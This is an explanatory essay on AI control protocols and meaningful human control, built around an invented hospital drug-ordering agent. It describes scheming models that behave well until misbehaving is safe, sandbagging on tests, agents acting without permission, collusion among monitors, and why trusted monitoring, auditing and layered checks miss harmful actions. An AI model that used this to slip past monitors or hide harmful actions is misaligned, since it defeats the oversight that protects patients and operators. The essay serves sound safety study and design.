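# AI control protocols and meaningful human control: safety without trusting a model's motivations

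## Two meanings of keeping AI under control

AI control is an approach to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that secures the system around a model so that the system stays safe even if the model intends harm. Meaningful human control is a standard that came out of the debate on autonomous weapons and that philosophers later extended to other machines. A system meets this standard when it follows the relevant human reasons and some person can answer for what it does. In everyday speech both count as keeping AI under control, and an organisation that wants to hand work to an AI system has reason to care about both. But AI control concerns what a possibly hostile model could cause, while meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines, even when nothing in it is hostile.

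### Agents and their motivations

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. Developers shape its behaviour by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs score well on training tasks, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. An AI agent uses a model to pursue a goal. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from systems that only answer: an agent plans many steps, breaks a broad goal into smaller ones, uses tools and chooses its actions with little supervision. The paper's example is a secretary agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, sorting her messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and declining minor requests, at a rate of dozens of items an hour. The agent would save her almost no time if she approved every item before it went out, but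 if she only looked at the overall pattern from time to time, she would learn of some harms after they had happened.

Operators of older automation had fewer worries of this kind. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, points out that an agent running on a language model can misinterpret an instruction, while a drone that flies between preset waypoints cannot. The agent has to interpret the instruction, form a picture of its surroundings and revise its plan as that picture changes.

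People who work on AI safety also speak of a model's motivations. The word need not imply feelings or consciousness. To say that a model has a certain motivation is to say that its behaviour, over a wide range of circumstances, tends towards a certain result, and that the model finds another route when something blocks the usual one. A chess program wants to win in this thin sense. With a chess program the designers chose the aim. With a large language model training leaves behind dispositions that nobody selected one by one, and Baum and colleagues note that an agent may have inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from what its principal has laid down. (A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts.)

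Watching what a model does may not reveal its motivations. Suppose that two models have each completed a thousand tasks correctly, one because it aims at what its principal wants, and the other because mistakes would lead its operators to retrain or remove it before it could pursue a different aim. Their records would look the same. The models would behave differently only in a situation where the second could achieve its aim at little risk, and testers find that situation very hard to stage, since a capable model may recognise a test. A longer record does help testers detect unintentional errors, because a model that goes wrong at random once in a hundred tasks will soon make a mistake they can see, but it helps much less against a model that waits until misbehaving is safe.

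Asking the model does not settle the matter either, because its answers are open to the same doubt. Baum and colleagues partly answer the objection that firms manage well enough without being able to inspect their human employees' motives. A manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, and can rely on the years of professional training and shared working habits behind the answer. An agent has no such history, and a conversation is not guaranteed to change its underlying dispositions. A clean record therefore leaves the question open, though this does not show that any particular model is deceiving anyone.

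### AI control

Researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. One response is to work on the model itself. Intent alignment means that a model tries to do what its principals want. Corrigibility is a disposition to accept correction and shutdown, and it would be valuable even in a model with the wrong aims, since its operators could still stop it.

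To accept a correction, an agent has to act on it as well as acknowledge it. Sahoo proposes to measure this by dividing the change in behaviour that a correction produces by the change that the operator intended. A ratio of 1 means that the correction took full effect, and a ratio near 0 means that the agent carried on almost as before. In Sahoo's fictional example, a commander orders a group of surveillance drones to disregard a suspected false target. One drone formally acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target area, for a ratio of 0.4.

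Both properties are desirable, but operators who cannot establish them still have to decide whether to use the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, set out AI control as a research programme in 2023. The programme assumes that the model may be working against its operators and relies on safeguards around the model for safety. A bank similarly requires a second signature on large payments without first investigating the clerk's honesty or implying that the clerk is dishonest.

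The vocabulary follows from that assumption. An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to do serious harm and whose motivations, which may be good, nobody has established. A trusted model, usually a weaker one, is one that its operators judge very unlikely to be scheming, though it may still make many mistakes. A control protocol is a fixed arrangement of monitors, limits and reviews that a model's actions must pass through. Containment is the general name for these measures, which restrict what a model can do whatever its motivations.

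For some years the danger was largely hypothetical. In 2026 developers reported that agents under test had acted on real outside systems without permission.

### Meaningful human control

The other idea is ten years older and began with a dispute over British defence policy. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The note said it would take only a small technical step to get from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensors. It also said such an attack would be legal, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

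*Killer Robots*, an April 2013 paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons, set the two statements side by side. It observes that a human always sets some of the parameters of a mission, and that this alone cannot be enough control. A promise of human control therefore rules out very little unless it is more specific. The group's director, Thomas Nash, made the same complaint when campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots, the coalition for a ban. According to IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, he said that the promise was important but that the government had to say what it meant.

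Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over every individual attack, which it said requires at least three things. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the outcome. Control over each individual attack matters because a person who approves a long series of attacks in advance cannot consider each target and its setting at the time of the attack.

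The phrase caught on quickly, but it soon drew the same complaint that Article 36 had made against the government. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the term and calls the idea intuitively appealing, though nobody had defined it precisely. People had begun to drop the words about individual attacks, so it was no longer clear whether the control was supposed to be over the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others thought that a reliable and predictable design could count as control. UNIDIR also noted a problem with a strict reading, which was that the defence analyst Paul Scharre had found that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed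 set of minimum standards.

UNIDIR also suggested that a precise definition might be unnecessary, since the law of war has long worked with terms such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines. That is a fair point about treaties, which states and courts can interpret over decades, but it is less help to an engineer who has to know what to build or an official who has to approve the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what the phrase means, and so could not tell which regulations or design guidelines followed from it. The proposals made at the time support this argument. One scholar held that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks could preserve meaningful control, while others insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack.

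Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven began from the observation that a person can be "in the loop" and control very little. Someone may have the task of pressing a button whenever a light goes on, and the machine does not proceed until they do, but they have neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. Making a real causal difference is also not enough if the person cannot respond properly under the circumstances or does not understand what the system can do. Criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Holding an operator responsible without these would be unfair, and a prosecutor might find it difficult to secure a conviction.

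Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their positive account on an idea from the literature on free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza say that people have guidance control when they act from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or facts changed. The tracing condition requires that at least one person understands the system and their own responsibility for its effects. Neither condition is specific to weapons, and the two philosophers intended the account to cover civilian systems too, with self-driving cars as their main example.

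Diplomatic work on human control lags behind the philosophical work. A group of government experts adopted a text on autonomous weapons in September 2026, and it affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), however, states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the text, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, explainability or traceability. A UN transcript records Turkey's understanding that the words about control and judgment create no new legal standard. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

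By then the weapons debate had begun to overlap with AI control. After the Geneva conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross pressed for a treaty and gave as one reason AI's growing capacity to operate outside the control of its developers, evaluators or users, according to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas ante los avances* (2026).

### An invented example: ordering medicines for a hospital

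Both standards apply to ordinary work. In a hypothetical hospital, an AI agent orders the medicines. It reads the stock records, ward requests, and suppliers' prices and delivery times. It then decides what to buy, how much and when, and places the orders. The agent is an untrusted model because it is capable, patients depend on what it does, and nobody has established its motivations.

The hospital has therefore put the agent under a control protocol. The agent can buy only from an approved list of suppliers, and it cannot change its own permissions. Before an order goes out, a smaller trusted model compares it with the stock records and past use, and flags it if it looks suspicious, a check called trusted monitoring. The hospital's pharmacists then approve, change or refuse the flagged orders. Their work is a form of auditing, the close examination of a selection of a model's actions. The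 other orders go out without anyone reading them. The hospital could have the pharmacists read every order, but then they would be back to doing much of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

The protocol is meant to stop a scheming agent from letting the stock of an emergency drug run down or ordering the wrong strength of a common one. But an agent with no hidden goal might keep costs low, as instructed, by stocking very little of a medicine that only a few patients need. The patients and the doctors on the ward would object if they knew. Whether anything in the arrangement responds to their objection is a separate question from whether the agent is dangerous.

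Anyone who approves the arrangement therefore has to determine both whether the agent could do serious harm if it wanted to and whether the hospital's ordering as a whole responds to the reasons of the people it serves.

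## What the safety claim says and whom it still trusts

If the hospital's managers ask whether the ordering agent could do serious harm if it wanted to, a plain yes or no will not help them much. They also need to know what counts as serious, over what period, and with which safeguards working. Under AI control, an operator answers with a claim that fixes all of these. For every motivation that the model might have, given capabilities no greater than C and safeguards S, the probability of harm H during deployment D is at most p. With m standing for a motivation, the claim is:

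P(H during D | m, capabilities ≤ C, S) ≤ p, for every m

The hospital might fill in the terms as follows, with invented figures.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| C | The most the model can do, ability by ability | No better than an experienced buyer at writing orders that look routine; unable to break into other hospital systems |
| S | The safeguards, in working order | The approved list of suppliers, fixed permissions, the monitoring model, and pharmacists who review flagged orders |
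| H | The harm in question | A patient dies or suffers serious injury because the agent ordered the wrong medicine or failed to order the right one |
| D | The deployment | This version of the agent, at one hospital, for six months |
| p | The highest acceptable probability | 1 in 1,000 over the whole six months |

C is a list of abilities because a model may be far better than a pharmacist at one task and worse at another. The claim applies only while the model stays within the limit on every ability that matters.

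The claim has to hold for every motivation because nobody at the hospital knows how likely the agent is to be scheming. The overall probability of harm is an average of the probabilities under each possible motivation, weighted by how likely each motivation is, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So if the probability is at most p under every motivation, it is at most p overall, and the managers need not agree on how likely scheming is. Among models with the same abilities, one that aims at H and pursues it as well as it can is the most likely to bring it about, so testers can concentrate on that case instead of working through every motivation.

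A clean record would not establish the claim. Suppose the agent places 200 orders a day, or about 36,000 in six months. To keep the probability of harm over the whole period below 1 in 1,000, the average probability per order has to stay below about 1 in 36 million. Six months without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 1 in 12,000. Even that calculation assumes that orders go wrong independently of each other, whereas a scheming model would choose when to act. The hospital therefore needs evidence that the agent has no workable way of causing the harm.

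### Options and motivations

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how to get an AI system into that position. He calls this option control, which shapes what the system can do, as opposed to motivation control, which shapes what it wants. An earlier essay in the series gives the example of an employee who considers stealing about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to spend her life on the run. Her decision depends on how much she likes her current job, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears arrest. Her employer could change her options by securing the payment system or raising her salary. Changing how much she minds stealing would be motivation control.

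Securing the payment system would support a safety claim that holds whatever an employee wants. Raising salaries would not, because a higher salary might restrain an employee who wants money but would do nothing about one who wants to ruin the company. Carlsmith counts rewards for cooperative AI systems as a form of option control, and they may well be useful. However, an operator cannot rely on them in the safety claim, because a reward works only on a model that wants it.

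The alternative is an alignment claim that the model's motivations lie within a safe range. Carlsmith, writing shortly before he was due to join the AI developer Anthropic, argues that a model could have quite alien motivations and still be safe, as long as it rejects the dangerous options it actually encounters. He compares such a model to an image classifier that is reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no human would make on specially contrived pictures. On this view, the hospital's agent has to turn down opportunities to harm patients that arise in ordering medicines, but it doesn't have to share the pharmacists' values in general.

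Evidence for this is hard to get because testers can safely watch the model only where a bad choice would do little damage, and must then predict what it will do where a bad choice could be catastrophic. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think such predictions are always hopeless, since he is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. With a model, though, testers may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad, the model may be deceiving them, and they have little insight into how it reaches its decisions. But unlike anyone who studies people, they can run a model through an enormous number of situations at computer speed.

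The control claim needs a different kind of test. In what Carlsmith calls stress-testing, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) tries to defeat the safeguards. The team must be about as capable as the model and try its hardest, and the system it attacks must resemble the real one in the ways that matter. The hospital could use a copy of its ordering system with invented patients. If the red team fails, this is evidence for the claim but not proof, because the model may find a way past the safeguards that the team missed.

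Different discoveries would also overturn the two claims. If the red team gets an order for the wrong strength of a drug past the safeguards, the control claim fails even if the agent would never attempt this, and the alignment claim is unaffected. If the monitor instead catches the agent deliberately ordering the wrong strength, the alignment claim fails, but the control claim may still hold because the safeguards worked. The hospital would still have good reason to stop using the agent.

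Carlsmith recommends pursuing both kinds of control as far as possible, so that one can make up for failures in the other. He points out that societies already do this with crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. He expects option control to become harder as models improve. A very capable model might find strategies that people could neither anticipate nor recognise in progress. To block those strategies, people would need help from AI systems of comparable ability, and some reason to trust those systems. He is therefore most optimistic about option control for earlier, weaker models, and thinks heavy reliance on it should be temporary.

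### Safety from the way systems fit together

Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that safety can come from how AI systems are put together, even if none of them is trustworthy on its own. He proposes that several models compete to draw up plans and criticise one another's. People choose among the plans, with advice from other systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and separate systems check the budget, the milestones and compliance with the rules, and report to people. Drexler compares this to the way large human organisations already work.

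Drexler argues that the risk of the systems colluding depends on conditions that designers control. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to take part. Designers can instead use many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, limit communication between them, give each a single decision with no memory of earlier ones, and ensure that one dissenting critic is enough to expose a deception. He adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to do most of this, because varied proposals and critics produce better answers.

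The argument depends on how different the systems are. Suppose each of three critics has a 1 in 5 chance of staying silent about a harmful plan. All three will stay silent about 1 plan in 125 if their decisions are independent, but about 1 in 5 if they are copies that always decide alike. Carlsmith notes that copies of a model are highly correlated in their alignment, and that some correlation probably persists between models from different companies that use similar training methods. He also considers it very risky to rely on untrusted overseers to control superintelligent systems, because a system whose strategies people cannot detect may also be able to collude undetected. Designers can check how many critics there are and which channels connect them, but they cannot directly check whether the critics' dispositions differ, because that is again a question about motivations. Drexler's approach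 removes the need to trust any one system, but its users still have to trust that the systems will not all fail together.

### Trust, reliance and the hospital's overseers

An operator can rely on a model without trusting it. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with a shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on the security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They rely on the shop, but to trust the shopkeeper they would have to rely on his good will towards them. Someone who trusts another person can be betrayed, whereas Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would merely have been disappointed if he had slept in.

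The hospital relies on its agent to read the stock records correctly and work out how much insulin a ward will need, but not on the agent's good will to prevent H. But Baier also describes trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with a particular thing and usually gives them some discretion in looking after it. Under the control claim, the hospital withdraws trust from the agent only for the harms listed under H. The agent still has discretion over the hospital's budget and over whether a patient with a minor complaint gets a medicine today or next week. If its dispositions are bad, it could do damage in both areas without making the claim false.

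The control claim gives the model no credit for good will, so it does not depend on whether a machine is the kind of thing people can trust. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allows that an agent may be artificial.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting people involves relying on them to be both competent and willing to do something. AI control uses "trusted" more narrowly, since operators who call a model trusted are judging only its willingness.

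Baier observes that even people who coerce others into cooperating have to trust the overseer. Similarly, the hospital can avoid trusting its agent only by trusting others.

The hospital trusts the people who estimated the agent's capabilities, because the safeguards are adequate only up to C. It cannot easily measure those capabilities itself, so it depends on the developer or an outside tester. Even an honest tester can use a flawed benchmark or overlook an important ability. Carlsmith also mentions sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Developers may notice this if they can predict a model's abilities from its training and from similar models' performance, and it falls well short. The tests also need to cover the right abilities. A general score for medical knowledge would not show how well the agent could disguise a harmful order as routine or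 persuade a pharmacist in a note.

The hospital still makes a claim about its monitoring model's motivations, though not about the agent's. Usually the argument is that the monitor is too weak to scheme effectively. Carlsmith gives human workers and very weak AI systems, such as GPT-4, as typical examples of trusted labour. Trusting a weak model is easier to defend than trusting a highly capable one, but it is still a judgement. If the monitor and the agent come from the same developer, the same training mistake may have affected both. Even an honest monitor will miss some bad orders.

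Some safeguards work without judging individual orders. Carlsmith compares overseers to the guards in a prison and the fixed parts of an AI system's environment to the bars. In the hospital, the bars are the supplier list and the agent's fixed permissions. A false entry in the stock database can make a harmful order look sensible to the monitor. The hospital therefore has to trust the technicians who maintain these systems and the staff who enter the stock figures.

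The pharmacists who review the flagged orders need the knowledge, time and motivation to do it properly. The hospital probably has better grounds for trusting their good will than anyone else's, since it has worked with many of them for years. But good will is not enough if the monitor flags an urgent order at midnight and nobody looks at it until morning. Refusing an order may also be unsafe. Carlsmith notes that overseers can often pause an AI system without danger, but that stopping it could be dangerous in some situations, such as a war. Similarly, holding up an order for a drug that has nearly run out may cause the harm that the review is meant to prevent. The safeguards should therefore include a quick way for the pharmacists to order the drug themselves.

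Finally, the hospital trusts the developer, which trained the agent, probably measured its capabilities, may have supplied the monitor, and could replace the agent with a new version overnight. The safety claim covers every motivation the model might have, but it depends on the developer being honest and careful. It also depends on the honesty and care of the hospital's managers, who could save money by cutting the pharmacists' hours. On alignment, Drexler similarly argues that a guarantee of good behaviour from AI systems would not be enough for safety, because the people who deploy them may be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. The hospital can reduce its dependence on the developer by commissioning independent tests and insisting on a contract that forbids unannounced updates, though it must then rely more on the testers.

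### Designing for knaves

Political writers made a similar assumption about people long before anyone applied it to machines. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorses the maxim that anyone who designs a government should suppose every man "a knave", with no aim but his private interest. He admits that it is strange for a maxim to be true in politics and "false in fact". He attributes this to people being less honest in public life than in private. Honour restrains an individual, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves its interests. And since an assembly decides by majority, if self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as though none of them were honest.

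AI control likewise designs around a pessimistic assumption without asserting that it is true. But Hume thought he knew what a knave wanted, so the designer of a constitution could use private interest to make a greedy man serve the public. Hume even explains the restraint of the House of Commons this way. He argues that the House had the power to take over the whole government, but that doing so was against the interest of most of its members, partly because the Crown had so many offices to give out. An operator who does not know a model's motivations cannot use them like this. Hume could also say from experience that most people are not knaves, while experience with models is much shorter and, for the reasons already given, harder to interpret.

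Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, objects that designing institutions for knaves can make ordinary people worse. Tena-Sánchez (2011) explains in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance* that most people in a reasonably law-abiding society follow the rules without working out whether it would pay to break them. A library user does not normally calculate the chances of stealing a book. Large rewards or harsh penalties can prompt such calculations and crowd out better motives. Workers whom managers treat as cheats may start to cheat, and an employee who watches the clock for fear of punishment will also notice when he could safely be late. Severe rules may also drive honest people out of an occupation. Since there are nearly always some chances to break the rules unseen, compliance may fall. Pettit would first screen out unsuitable people and options, then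 use sanctions that do not insult those who meant to comply anyway, and keep the harshest penalties for repeat offenders.

This theory is about people, so it can suggest things for developers to investigate, but it is not evidence of how AI models behave. Some of it does not apply to them. Models do not choose their occupations, so strict rules cannot drive the honest ones away. A model whose internal values stay fixed during a deployment will not gradually become resentful as an employee might, although any memory of earlier work could affect its responses. The objection is more plausible when developers use monitoring results in further training. If they reward a model whenever the monitor raises no flag, they may teach it to avoid flags rather than to avoid harm. Carlsmith also warns that agents have the strongest incentives to rebel when cooperation offers them only oppressive conditions,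 and that a model which has often met false offers and faked situations may not believe a genuine offer later.

Control protocols avoid part of Pettit's objection because they rely mainly on screening. An approved list of suppliers removes an option without threatening anyone, and Carlsmith is wary of punishing AI systems, for moral and practical reasons. But the objection applies fully to the people in the arrangement. If the hospital disciplines every pharmacist who approves an order that turns out badly, the others may start refusing any doubtful order to protect themselves. The hospital would then have damaged the good will its safeguards depend on.

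### When the claim expires

Suppose the developer replaces the hospital's agent with a more capable version, whose abilities exceed C. The new agent may still be unable to defeat the safeguards, but nobody has shown this, and the old claim no longer supports it. If the new agent can defeat them, the patients' safety depends on its not wanting to. Carlsmith calls this condition "vulnerability to motivations". He describes operators who knowingly accept this risk, but a hospital with an outdated estimate of C could be vulnerable without knowing it.

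An agent that has become able to cause harm may go on placing good orders, so the managers might see no change in its daily work. If the monitor begins to flag fewer orders, the agent may have become better at its job, or better at writing orders that get past the monitor. Someone has to test the agent again to find out. The hospital should ask for new tests when it adopts a new version, and also when it gives the same model access to email, a longer memory or another agent to work with, because the model can then do more. It should also ask for them if the agent does anything that the last estimate had ruled out.

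Tests are inexact, and capabilities may grow between them, so the hospital needs a safety margin. For each important ability, it can take the measured level and add the possible error and the growth expected before the next test. The total should not exceed the highest level at which a red team has tried and failed to defeat the safeguards. Suppose that level is 80, and the agent scores 65 with a possible error of 10. With no growth expected, the total is 75, so the hospital can continue. If it expects an update to add 10 points before the next test, the total rises to 85, and it needs a stronger red-team test before it accepts the update.

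The claim can also lapse when the agent has not changed. If the hospital halves the number of pharmacists on duty, the safeguards are no longer the ones the red team tested. In either case, the hospital can restrict what the agent may order, or have pharmacists read every order until new test results arrive. If it cannot afford safeguards that would hold against a more capable agent, it has to keep the old agent or find good evidence about the new one's motivations.

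## How far monitoring and auditing can be relied on

The safety claim holds only if the safeguards S work as well as the hospital expects. Most control protocols combine four arrangements, and each depends on a different assumption.

### Four arrangements

In trusted monitoring, the monitor scores how suspicious an agent's proposed action looks, using the records relevant to it. A fixed rule then lets the action through, blocks it or passes it to a person. The operators have to assume that the monitor is not scheming and that a weak monitor can recognise harm that a stronger agent has tried to conceal. The second assumption becomes harder to defend as the gap between the two models widens. The main drawback is the time reviewers need, since the monitor will also flag many harmless actions.

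Operators can close the capability gap between monitor and agent by using a second untrusted model as the monitor, perhaps a copy of the agent. The monitor's inputs and outputs stay the same. It can probably follow what the agent is doing, but the operators must now assume that it will report what it sees, and they know no more about its motivations than about the agent's. They can mix orders they know are harmful into the stream and remove a monitor that ignores them. This puts pressure on a scheming monitor only as long as it cannot tell the planted orders from real ones, so the operators need a steady supply of convincing fakes as well as a second capable model.

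In human auditing, people review a selection of actions, chosen by score, at random or both, and judge each one. This works only if the selection includes the harmful actions and the reviewers can recognise them in time. Reviewing takes skilled people's time, and takes longer if they have to look at series of actions. For example, an agent could run down the stock of a drug through fifty orders that each look sensible, and a pharmacist who read only one of them would find nothing wrong.

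A limit on permitted actions uses a rule that people wrote beforehand to allow or block each proposed action, without anyone having to read it. The limit applies to every order, however busy the pharmacists are. It works only if people can identify the dangerous actions in advance, the agent cannot cause the same harm by combining permitted actions, and the software enforces the rule. Tight limits also make the agent less useful, since a short list of approved suppliers would block a sensible purchase from a new one during a shortage. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts "least privilege", giving an agent only the permissions that its task needs, first among its principles for managing the risks of agents.

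*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, suggests letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions while people review those that are irreversible, high-impact or new. In the hospital, an order for bandages could go out without human review, while an order for concentrated potassium, which can stop a patient's heart, could always wait for a pharmacist to review it.

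### Auditing actions and auditing goals

A pharmacist can audit an agent's drug order by checking whether it fits the stock, the ward's needs and the drug's usual strength, without forming a view on why the agent wrote it. Someone else might try to infer the agent's motivations from its explanations, past choices or internal workings. People call both auditing, but only the first leaves motivations aside. The second runs into the difficulties already described.

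Financial auditors face a similar division. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing the internal controls of American public companies, they must assess whether top managers have sound integrity and ethical values. But the standard says there may be no documents showing how a control such as management's philosophy operates, and that asking people is not sufficient evidence that any control is effective. It ranks "re-performance", in which the auditor repeats the check, as the strongest kind of test. A pharmacist can do something close to this by working out from the stock records what the ward needs and comparing the result with the agent's order, but nobody can check a motive this way.

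Auditing a model's goals may still be worthwhile, because it could reveal signs of a hidden aim. But a clean result supports only the claim that the model is aligned, so the managers cannot cite it as a reason to employ fewer pharmacists.

### What reaches the pharmacists

Even a good monitor and careful pharmacists may stop few harmful orders when harmful orders are rare. Suppose the hospital belongs to a group that uses the same agent everywhere, and the agent places 100,000 orders in a month, of which 10 are seriously harmful. If the monitor flags 90% of the harmful orders and 1% of the harmless ones, it flags 9 harmful orders and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

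The pharmacists have time to read 200 of the 1,009 flagged orders properly. If they choose these at random, they will read about 1.8 of the 9 harmful ones on average. If they recognise 70% of the harmful orders they read, they will stop about 1.2. One harmful order is never flagged, about seven are flagged but never read, and an average of about 0.5 are read but not recognised as harmful.

The managers could try to improve any part of this.

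| Arrangement | Harmful orders read | Harmful orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Monitor flags every harmful order | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Pharmacists recognise 90% of harmful orders | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Pharmacists read 400 flagged orders | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Monitor flags only 0.2% of harmless orders | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Monitor ranks the harmful orders above all other flagged orders | 9.0 | 6.3 |
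| Pharmacists read every flagged order | 9.0 | 6.3 |

A monitor that never missed a harmful order would hardly help, because the extra flag would join more flags than reviewers can check. Cutting false alarms, or putting the worst orders first, does as much as hiring five times as many reviewers. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) similarly found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that looks for intruders in computer systems. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the software useless.

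This problem is easy to miss in a vendor's test results. If half the orders in a test set are harmful, the same monitor will be right about 99% of the time when it raises a flag, compared with 0.9% in the hospital. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore recommends starting from the number of cases an operator can review and using it to set the tolerable rate of false alarms, which is about 0.2% for the hospital. The paper also describes an obstacle to better ranking, which is that many monitors give only a few distinct scores. If too many harmless cases share the highest score, no threshold can bring false alarms down to the tolerable rate. For example, if the 9 flagged harmful orders tied for the top score with 500 harmless ones, the pharmacists would have to choose at random among the 509 and would stop about 2.5 harmful orders instead of 6.3.

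These averages still understate the risk, because H in the hospital's claim is a single death or serious injury, and one order may be enough to cause it. Any one harmful order currently has about seven chances in eight of getting through. Even with perfect ranking it would have a 37% chance, while the managers wanted the probability of harm over six months to be no more than 1 in 1,000. Monitoring and auditing of this quality cannot support that claim by themselves. The hospital has to rely mainly on limits that make the dangerous orders impossible, or on pharmacists who read every order of the few kinds that could kill someone.

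### Spot checks on what nobody flagged

A harmful order that isn't flagged can be caught only if someone also reads unflagged orders at random. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, worked out how much such spot checks can guarantee. In their simplest method, an auditor reads every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and a small random share γ of the rest. An error found below the threshold lowers the threshold a little, while an error found by a spot check raises it a lot, because that error represents many others in decisions that nobody read.

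With this method, the share of errors that escape audit stays near a target that the user sets, even if later errors depend on earlier audits. The expected gap between the share and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the size of the threshold's steps, γ is the rate of spot checks, and n is the expected number of errors. If η is 0.1 and γ is 1%, the bound is 110/n. With 11,000 expected errors, the expected gap is at most one percentage point. With 10, the bound is 11, which guarantees nothing because a share cannot exceed 1.

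For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that measures escaped errors as a share of all decisions. Its margin would be 110 in 100,000 orders. The hospital has only 10 harmful orders, so the guarantee would hold even if all of them went out.

The method is better suited to frequent, ordinary mistakes. In one experiment on 7,040 language model responses, about 30% of them unsafe, the error rates were close to the targets. The proofs also assume that the auditor is always right. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when businesses can deploy agents, shows how much a reviewer's accuracy can matter. When human review was assumed to succeed 80% of the time instead of 90%, the average share of cases that had to go to a person rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Of 496 deployment policies, 311 then sent every case to review, which amounts to not using the agent.

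### Two checks that miss the same thing

Developers often layer several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence in depth. A second safeguard adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first.

Suppose that two monitors each miss a harmful order with probability m (which here stands for a miss rate rather than a motivation). If their misses are independent, both miss with probability m². Otherwise one has to add the covariance of the two misses, which is their correlation r multiplied by the variance of a single miss, m(1 − m). This gives:

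P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

If each monitor misses 10% of harmful orders (m = 0.1), 1% get past both when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), and 5.5% do when r = 0.5. In the second case, adding the second monitor cuts misses to a little over half, though the hospital may have expected a cut to a tenth. At r = 1, the second monitor catches nothing that the first one misses.

Measured correlations between AI models' errors are high enough to substantially reduce the benefit of a second monitor. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.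 At that correlation, two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful orders would both miss the same 6%.

Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People's errors on the same questions were more independent than the models' errors, which is a reason to keep a pharmacist as the check behind the monitor even if another model would be more accurate.

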